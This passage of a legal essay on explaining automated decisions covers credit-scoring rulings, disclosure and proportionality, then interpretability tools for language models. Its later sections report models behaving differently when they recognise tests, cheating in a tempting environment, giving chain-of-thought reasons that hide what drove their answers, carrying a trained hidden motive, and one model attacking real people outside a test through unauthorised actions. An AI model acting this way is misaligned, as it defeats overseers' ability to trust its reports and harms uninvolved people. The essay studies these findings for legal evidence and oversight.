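With 250 criteria and a similar linear formula, they would need about 251 letters that stated the exact inputs and *z*. Exact totals for each type of data would make this easier, because people could work out the weights for each type separately. If the criteria were spread evenly over the six types, 42 letters might be enough. Rounded grades such as "strongly negative" reveal far less but still show a person which types of data to check. A court could therefore accept that the trade secret matters and still allow SCHUFA only to round its figures. Reconstruction is also harder in practice than in theory. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA campaign collected about 2,800 people's reports, and the journalists who analysed them could not recover the formula.

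### Who has to have been refused first

The new judgments make it easier for consumers to prove that a score was decisive. Rejected customers struggle to prove this because they can't see how the bank made its decision. In June 2025 the appeal court in Nuremberg put the burden of proof entirely on the consumer, reasoning that the credit bureau couldn't see how the bank decided either (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). Rijo reports that the Federal Court of Justice has now held that six appeal courts asked too much of consumers. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a guest comment on the German news site netzpolitik.org, calls the new approach a "lightning and thunder" rule. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows immediately, judges presume that the score caused it. SCHUFA can presumably still show that the bank had another reason, such as the customer's income.

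Hubrig is much more critical of the other half of the rulings. People who want to know how SCHUFA assesses them have no right to the detailed explanation until they have been refused a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards. The court even doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

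Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) took a similar approach in a case it decided in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the score, reasoning that such scores generally determine what happens to a customer. The higher court overturned the order because nobody had established that anyone had taken a particular decision about him, and the mere possibility of harm was not enough.

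Such a threshold limits the burden on the bureau, because few of the roughly 68 million people SCHUFA holds data on have recently been refused anything. But explanations then arrive too late to prevent the harm. By the time someone learns that SCHUFA relied on a wrong entry and has it corrected, another tenant will have moved into the flat. People can at least ask for the data behind their scores without having been refused, because that right doesn't depend on an automated decision.

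SCHUFA has been moving to a new score since spring 2026. It advertises the score's twelve criteria as transparent, though Hubrig is sceptical. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. The secrecy argument will be harder to make if a bureau can explain its current score and still sell it.

### Whether an explanation helps people cheat

Public authorities usually have no trade secrets of their own, so they are more likely to object that people will game the system, as the Dutch state did in the SyRI case. *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) analyses this objection and the complaint that explanations overburden officials. Under Article 23 of the GDPR, an authority can limit the right of access only if a clear and precise law allows it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Warthon argues that the authority also has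 to prove the danger. It should show, for instance, that disclosure would let people evade the system and that it could not explain the decision in another way.

To game a model, people need to know which inputs stand in for the thing the authority cares about and how they affect the result, and they must be able to change those inputs. Protesters who know how facial recognition works can wear masks or make-up. But a benefits claimant can't change her age, and she can't easily hide a second garage if the authority gets its data from the land register. Some changes even improve the authority's data, such as when a claimant cancels an old registration because she has learned that two addresses raise her risk score.

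For the invented benefits authority, the risk therefore depends a great deal on what it discloses.

| Disclosure | Use to someone who wants to cheat |
|---|---|
| How often the model is wrong, and for whom | Practically none |
| The list of inputs | Some, if they are easy to fake |
| The reasons for one past flag | Some, mainly for that person's next claim |
| Exact weights and thresholds | Considerable |

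Suppose the model flags people whose bank balance rises by more than €5,000 in a year. A fraudster who knows the figure can keep the increase to €4,900. If he knows only that the authority looks at bank balances, which he probably suspected already, he has to guess the threshold. Amsterdam published the full list of inputs to its welfare model, so at least one city judged this risk acceptable. The risk of gaming is a strong reason to withhold thresholds but quite a weak reason to withhold error rates. An authority that uses it to withhold everything fails the necessity step, because it could have published the error rates without helping anyone cheat.

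The authority can also measure gaming. In the earlier example, a random check of 2,000 unflagged claims found 10 that were wrongly paid. If an explanation caused half of the 1,500 wrongful claims that the model catches to go undetected, the same check would find about 26. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. The authority could give fuller explanations in one region first and compare the results. Random checks also deter fraud, because nobody can avoid them by studying the model.

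Warthon adds that officials may also want secrecy to hide the fact that the system is badly designed. An authority that withholds how its model works should therefore show that it has dealt with the likely flaws. It could describe how it chose the training data and what it did to prevent bias, little of which would help a fraudster.

### Whether the work is excessive

The GDPR allows a deployer to refuse a request, or charge for it, if the deployer can prove that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Warthon cites guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that a burden on public budgets is not a sufficient reason to restrict people's rights. The legal scholar René Mahieu argues that complexity alone is not sufficient either. More complex processing brings heavier burdens, but a proportionality test must determine whether they justify a restriction.

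An older Dutch case shows how the CJEU weighs administrative effort. Rotterdam deleted its records of who had received residents' personal data after one year, so it couldn't tell one resident about earlier disclosures of his data. The CJEU ruled in 2009 that storing such records for a long time might be an excessive burden, but that one year did not strike a fair balance when the city kept the basic data much longer. A benefits authority that deletes an old version of its model might have a similar problem, because it can't explain a score it can't reproduce, and it could have avoided this by keeping a copy.

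Explaining a decision will often cost little compared with carrying it out. If all 5,000 claimants whom the model picks asked for an explanation, and an official spent 20 minutes on each, the authority would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Investigating the claimants would surely take far longer.

A more serious difficulty is that the authority may not have the information. Warthon points out that the GDPR makes the controller responsible for answering and for justifying any refusal, although the provider usually knows much more about the model. A contract can require the provider to help, but public bodies often have too little bargaining power to change large suppliers' terms. Warthon would prefer a legal duty on providers. The AI Act partly achieves this by requiring the provider to inform the deployer, but the deployer may still not learn what a claimant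 needs to know. A court should give this difficulty little weight if the authority bought the model without securing the right to explain it, just as it should when a provider chose an opaque design.

### Different recipients for different information

There are usually milder options than publishing a model or keeping it entirely secret. Warthon suggests having an independent intermediary check the system, or having the recipient sign a confidentiality agreement. A court can combine these measures so that each recipient sees only what their task requires.

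| Recipient | What she could see | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Her data, the main reasons, a few tested changes | Checking that the explanation is true |
| An expert sworn to secrecy | The model, with freedom to query it | Telling the person everything she finds |
| A judge in private | The disputed material and the expert's report | Hearing the person's reply to evidence she hasn't seen |
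| A regulator | All the information it needs, without a lawsuit | Finding time for every complaint |

This arrangement changes the balance considerably. If Dun & Bradstreet sent CK its formula, the company might lose a valuable secret, and CK would gain little because she probably couldn't use it. In Alexy's terms, that might be a serious interference for a light gain. Showing the formula to an expert under a duty of secrecy might be only a light interference for an important gain, because the company would lose much less and the expert could tell the court whether the explanation was accurate.

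The GDPR already entitles European regulators to all the information they need for their tasks, and it binds their staff to professional secrecy even after they leave the job. Regulators can use these powers before anyone has been refused a loan. This could fill some of the gap that Hubrig complains about, if regulators have staff who can analyse a model.

Private disclosure to a judge is more problematic, because courts normally decide on evidence that both sides can discuss. The EU's directive on trade secrets offers one possible approach. In lawsuits about stolen secrets, it allows judges to publish a redacted judgment and to restrict documents and hearings to a limited group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Viennese court referred to these rules when it asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU did not say whether CK's lawyer could see what the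 firm gave the court, so national judges will have to decide. A lawyer who may examine the model but not discuss it with the client can at least question the expert closely.

Experts also need workable conditions, because secrecy rules can be so strict that they learn nothing from an inspection. In 2021 an appeals court in New Jersey considered TrueAllele, a program with about 170,000 lines of code that had linked a murder suspect, Corey Pickett, to DNA on a weapon. The company had offered to let his expert read the code, but only if the expert took notes by hand and accepted a heavy penalty for any leak. The court required the company to give proper access under a protective order.

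### Proportional evidence in American lawsuits

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but a person who sues can demand evidence from the other side before trial. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this to evidence that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Under another part of the rule, they routinely order that a trade secret be revealed only in a specified way.

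Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have tested the rule on a large scale. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that it should search them itself and produce only the relevant ones. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He noted that the sample was a small part of what OpenAI had stored, that the company would remove details identifying users, and that no precedent required the court to choose the least burdensome form of evidence.

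The last point separates the American rule from the test in the European cases on this subject. A court applying the necessity step would have to ask whether OpenAI's own search would have served the plaintiffs equally well. There is a decent argument that it wouldn't, because they would have had to trust their opponent to find the evidence against itself. But the American judge could uphold the order without settling that question. The conversations are also behavioural evidence. They show what ChatGPT wrote, so the plaintiffs can look for copied text without knowing how the model produced it.

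A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota is closer to the benefits example. Families of elderly patients say the company used a model called nH Predict to decide how long it would pay for care after a hospital stay, and that the model overrode doctors' judgment. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed their claims for breach of contract to continue. Most of the Rule 26 factors favour broad disclosure here, because the patients' health is at stake, the insurer is rich, and only the insurer and its suppliers know how the model works. But the contract claims concern whether the insurer let a model replace the clinical judgment it had promised, and records of how employees used the predictions could be better evidence of that than the model's weights.

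CK would probably have done badly under the American rule. Her phone contract was worth €240 over two years, hardly enough to justify the cost of an expert unless she joined many other customers in a class action. The European right to an explanation doesn't depend on the amount in dispute. But it covers only the decision made about that person, whereas American plaintiffs who get past the early stages of a lawsuit can sometimes obtain internal documents about how a company designed, tested and used its model.

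## What can be shown about the workings of large language models

A court that orders a credit bureau to disclose everything gets a formula that an expert can use to work out why a customer's score was low. With a large language model, the expert gets billions of weights, and nobody can yet work out from them why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers can answer narrower questions, such as whether the model picks up a claimant's nationality from her file and whether that affects its output. How much of this a deployer could show a court depends on the method and on whether the deployer has access to the model's internals.

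Suppose the benefits authority replaces its fraud model with a language model that reads each claimant's whole file, including letters and caseworkers' notes, and recommends whether to investigate her. The model is also an agent, meaning it can take steps of its own, such as looking up an address in a register. The authority rents it from the provider over the internet. A claimant suspects that the model picks out people with foreign names.

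### What the deployer can see

The authority sends the model a file and gets back a recommendation, usually with some reasoning. It can record the exchange, change a detail in the file and run the model again. But it can't see the model's activations or weights, so it can't use mechanistic interpretability. It may not even see the full chain of thought, because some providers show customers only a summary.

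The provider can see all of this, but it doesn't have the claimants' files and has little reason to study how its model treats the claimants. It usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. Roughly four of its about 210 pages deal with the model's internals. A judge could learn from it how the model did on general tests of bias, but not how it processes a benefits file.

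Even specialists get limited access. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could query Mythos 5.1 and see its reasoning for ten business days, but otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Its assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November (METR) also rested on queries and information from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's own risk analysis using only the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers expect better terms in future. METR's two evaluations were about how well the models can do AI research, and the review was about the risk of harmful behaviour. None of the three was about explaining decisions, but a benefits office is unlikely to get more access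 than METR did.

The authority could avoid the problem by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect. If such a model reads files about as well as the rented one, claimants can argue at the necessity step that using it is the milder measure, because an independent expert could examine it without the provider's permission. Even with access, the expert could learn only as much as the methods below allow.

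### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each word or part of a word as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest mechanistic method is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains to recognise a concept in those numbers:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a direction learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. To build a probe for nationality, an analyst would collect the model's activations on the files of claimants whose nationality she knows.

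Probes take little compute and can be accurate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained one to recognise deception in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. It detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. They still thought its performance was not good enough for a robust defence.

In the benefits case, the bigger problem is that a probe shows only that information is present. A model that reads a claimant's place of birth will almost certainly represent her nationality, just as an official who reads the file will know it. The claimant needs evidence that the model uses her nationality. The analyst can test this by suppressing the direction *w* and running the files again. Suppose 60 of 1,000 recommendations change, compared with 10 when the analyst suppresses a random direction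 of the same size. Nationality then probably affects some recommendations, although the direction *w* might also carry other information, such as the language of the letters.

A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. Single neurons are a poor place to look for anything else, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* suggests that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of features:

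$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. An analyst then looks at the texts that activate a feature and labels it, for example, as "second address".

A sparse autoencoder loses information when it rebuilds a model's activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes one with 16 million features, trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI reported that when GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoder features were worse than plain probes at detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. Anthropic's researchers still use the method, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) present a new variant of it in *Circuits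 Updates*.

An experiment by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, shows what good evidence from features might look like. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions they gave it, each with two options. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a feature linked to refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%, so the feature accounted for about 87% of the loss. The claim about the cause is specific, and the suppression test could have refuted it. But Goel and colleagues call the work preliminary, and a short question with two options is much simpler than a claimant's file.

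### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on a method that follows a single answer through the whole model. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers train a replacement for part of the model that does its calculations with readable features instead of neurons.
2. They run one prompt and record which features are active and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. Error terms stand for whatever the replacement misses.
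3. They remove the less important connections, then group and label the remaining features. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives an example that a judge could follow without any training in computer science. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph of the model's internal steps led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

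Most cases are less clear. In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model on its own produced the same next word as the original model only about half the time. The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph left out much of the computation and didn't show why the model paid attention to some words and not others. They needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

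The method is too slow to explain every individual recommendation. At three hours each, graphs for 5,000 recommendations would take one person about nine years of full-time work, even if the method worked equally well on files of many pages. An expert could more reasonably use it on a few short test cases to find out how the model produces a pattern that somebody has already noticed.

### Tools that describe activations in words

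Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that needs less interpretation by specialists. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

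$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

A score of 1 would be perfect, and guessing the average activation every time would score 0. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this training. A court should not take this to mean that the descriptions explain 60% to 80% of the model's behaviour, because the part of an activation they miss might decide a case.

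The training rewards a description for letting the other copy rebuild the activation, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked some descriptions by intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such planning in Claude Opus 4.6. Where the description mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit", they changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the activation and fed the difference into the model. The intervention worked about half the time.

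The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An expert can catch such a mistake by rereading the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was inferring. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

The tool has been most convincing when it led to evidence that people could check without it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly identified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. In court, the data would be much better evidence than the descriptions.

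Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it. The tool helped, but an investigator who misses the motive at least 85% of the time can't assure a court that a model has no hidden motives. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of words or word parts for every activation. At 300 per activation, it would have to write about 1.5 million to describe a 5,000-word file at one layer.

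Tools that need less computation give less detail. The Jacobian lens uses a fixed calculation at each layer to list words for the concepts a model is representing. The calculation is based on how small changes in an activation affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the lens, and built a version that mostly filters them out. They published this version for an open-weight model, and Anthropic did the same with its natural language autoencoders. An authority that uses one of these models could therefore try both methods itself.

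### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

The chain of thought takes almost no effort to produce, and unlike an activation it is already in plain language. If it faithfully described how the model reached its recommendation, it would give claimants an excellent way to contest that recommendation. The experiments give reason to doubt that it does, and some of the most recent suggest that the problem is getting worse.

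In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on how much models can do without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected. Recommending an investigation is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model may not need its written reasoning to do it, and the text could then contribute little to the recommendation.

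In November, the LessWrong forum user peralice (2026) noticed that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its own programs wrongly (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Its descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative, but anyone with the code can check a mistake of this kind.

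AISI had earlier found a more serious mismatch. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. An authority that simply asks its model why it picked a claimant could get an equally unreliable answer.

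The most direct experiments are older ones by Chen and colleagues (2025). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A foreign name in a claimant's file could likewise influence a model's recommendation without appearing in its stated reasons.

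The attribution graphs of 2025 revealed a similar gap between a model's explanation and its computation in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", followed by the real question. The models often followed the pattern to a wrong answer. Of 426 explanations for answers influenced by this or another bias, only one mentioned the bias.

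The chain of thought still has some value. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, some of the reasoning must happen in the text. The text can also suggest claims for the authority to test. Suppose it gives the claimant's second address as the main reason for recommending an investigation. Because the model's answers vary, the authority can run it several times with the address and several times without it. If the model recommends an investigation in 18 of 20 runs with the address and 4 of 20 without it, the address clearly affects the recommendation.

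That is a counterfactual explanation, verified on the real model. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" in automated decisions, and the counterfactual comes much closer to this than the model's own account does. The authority can produce it without access to the model's internals.

### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural testing was the best evidence that the simpler fraud model worked. It may be weaker evidence for a language model, because the model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers programmed to do this, a language model can do it without being programmed to.

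In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model does what its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model acted on the possibility. Anthropic has a measure closer to this, the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internals link its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

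In an experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added one sentence to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

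Some arithmetic shows how much damage this could do to a deployer's evidence. Suppose an examiner runs 500 tests of whether the authority's agent looks up people in the register without permission, and it never does. She could normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.6%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only 20 runs are informative:

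$$1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.6\% \qquad\qquad 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%$$

She could then rule out only rates above 14%. This is the worst case, and the real effect is probably smaller, but she can't say how much smaller without measuring it.

Internal evidence can help show whether a test result is reliable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to 8%, according to the review *Balancing rigor and utility*. The intervention may have had side effects, but the 0% was clearly not safe to rely on.

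For its ordinary decisions, the authority has a simpler remedy. Investigators can check a random sample of recommendations that the model made in normal use, where there is no test for it to recognise. Using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The results of checking real decisions would be about as good as the earlier results for the simpler model.

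This doesn't work for rare and dangerous actions, since nobody wants to wait for an agent to misuse real records. Experts can also disagree about what good results mean. When Anthropic and AISI repeated the cybersecurity scenario, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether better training explains this or the models noticed the test. A court with only the results could not tell which explanation was right.

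### What a court could reasonably require

| Evidence | Who can produce it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of real recommendations | Deployer | How often the model is right, and for whom |
| Runs with edited files | Deployer | Whether a name or address changes the result |
| Chain of thought | Deployer, if the provider shows it | Which reasons to test |
| Probe with suppression | Anyone with the weights | Whether an internal concept affects the result |
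| Attribution graph | Anyone with the weights | How the model reached a short answer |
| Description in words | Anyone with the weights | Where an expert should look next |

All six can pass the suitability step for some purpose, because the step requires only a minimal contribution to that purpose. The chain of thought is suitable as a source of leads, but it is doubtful as an authority's explanation of a decision, because it often leaves out what mattered.

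The necessity test is harder to meet for methods that need the model's weights. If the claimant suspects discrimination, the authority can take 1,000 files, replace the names with typically Dutch ones, and compare the recommendations. A provider facing a demand to open its model would argue that this comparison answers the question more directly than a probe and reveals no secrets. The provider would usually be right, provided the examiner also changes less obvious clues to origin, such as place of birth.

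A demand for internal evidence is easier to defend if outside tests can't settle the question. They may be unable to if the model recognises the tests, if the behaviour is too rare or dangerous to wait for, or if something has already gone wrong and the court needs to know why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates a case of this last kind. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, and whether it had misunderstood the situation or knew what it was doing mattered a good deal. An earlier Anthropic system card had reported that, according to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware while taking some reckless actions that they are transgressive.

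At the balancing step, the provider's burden is considerable. The model's weights are probably the provider's most valuable secret, and analysing them takes scarce experts a lot of time. A court could reduce the burden by letting the provider's own staff run the analysis that an independent expert designs, as long as the expert can watch and repeat it. How strongly the claimant's interest counts against this burden depends on how much such an analysis can prove.

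In Alexy's terms, that is a question about *R₂*, the certainty that the system achieves its aim. An intervention that changes the output as predicted might make a specific claim about the model plausible, but a serious interference requires a reliable claim, and the intervention would seldom establish that by itself. The authority would do better to base its case on checks of real recommendations and use internal evidence as support.

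These methods may help claimants more than deployers. If suppressing nationality changes 60 recommendations, the claimant has found a problem, even if the analysis covers only a fraction of the model. The authority would need to show that nationality has no effect by any route, which it can't do with a method that misses half the computation.

### Whether internal evidence will carry legal weight

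Researchers disagree about how far these methods will improve. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, argues that people have mostly not tried to use them in the cases that matter most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which contained mainly the agents' own reasoning. The published reports mention no analysis of the model's internals, and the investigators couldn't query the main model afterwards. Henry argues that reading a model's activations doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it might still work on a model that behaves differently under observation.

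A further reason for optimism, given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that developers now need these methods themselves. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team therefore works on monitoring activations directly and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also wants to explain those causes to the public, which is close to what an expert witness does.

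But the same update can support the sceptics. The team once aimed to understand fully how models work, and now concentrates on research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team had turned a year earlier from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. The benefits authority's model is one of those. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the new direction but raises the question of how researchers would notice if their measurable test problems stopped reflecting the real one.

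Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges have asked whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. A probe can meet these criteria fairly well, because an analyst can measure its error rate on examples with known answers. Natural language autoencoders meet them less well, because nobody can look up what the model really believed, so there is no true error rate to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could, however, check that signs of test awareness became rarer when they made a test more realistic.

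Courts usually have to decide a narrow question, such as whether a name affected a recommendation, so they don't need researchers to understand the whole model. A prediction about the model's internals that survives a fair test could soon be good enough. But an assurance that a model contains nothing objectionable would require methods that cover nearly all of its computation, and the two leading teams have stopped making such coverage their main goal.

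## What follows when the evidence cannot be produced

A deployer that can't produce the evidence a court wants may have a single decision overturned, lose permission to use the system, or lose a great deal of money. The consequence depends partly on what is missing. If the benefits authority can't explain why its model picked one claimant, a judge can cancel the action it took against her. If the authority can't show that the model works, all 5,000 people on the list have the same complaint.

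### Losing a decision or the whole system

In 2019 Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers whom the education ministry had assigned to schools by algorithm. Some had to move to distant provinces even though they had ranked other posts higher. The judges held that the procedure was defective simply because it was impossible to find out how the algorithm had assigned the posts, so the teachers didn't have to prove that the algorithm had made a mistake.

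For years the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches for shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, its accounting software. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon's reliability. Horizon is ordinary software that could be examined without interpretability research. But the defendants were in much the same position as someone facing an opaque model, because only the Post Office could get at the evidence that might have cleared them.

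A judge can also order the authority to decide again, but this helps only if the second decision has a different basis. An official who looks at the same unexplained flag will probably reach the same result. In the benefits example, investigators have already read the claimant's bank statements by the time she gets to court, so cancelling the flag also comes late.

A court that bars the whole system, as the Dutch judges in effect did with SyRI, protects even people who never sue. But a ban also ends any benefits the system provided, so a court may prefer to limit the system to uses that the evidence can support.

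### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions went to Uber, which had made them without human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022 (summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

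The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions (Article 22) and had told drivers too little about them (Article 13). Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

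A perfect explanation of the software would not have cleared Uber of the main charge, because Article 22 applies however well a company understands its system, though it might have helped with the second charge. The fine is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a deployer whose staff review every decision but can't explain the model.

The appeal could raise proportionality in another way, because the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate. Uber calls this one disproportionate and says that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That figure leaves out other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), and the maximum is 4%. Large fines often shrink or disappear. By May 2026,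 nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was still being contested.

The prohibition could also become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Customers could then no longer object that automating the decision wasn't necessary for their contract.

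### When a court must presume a defect

Fines go to the state, but a new EU law makes it easier for an injured person to get compensation when nobody can explain what a system did. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful, and now expressly covers software. The directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union, states that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

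Suppose a hospital uses a provider's software to decide which pneumonia patients can safely go home. The hospital sends home a woman with asthma, and she suffers permanent lung damage. She sues the provider.

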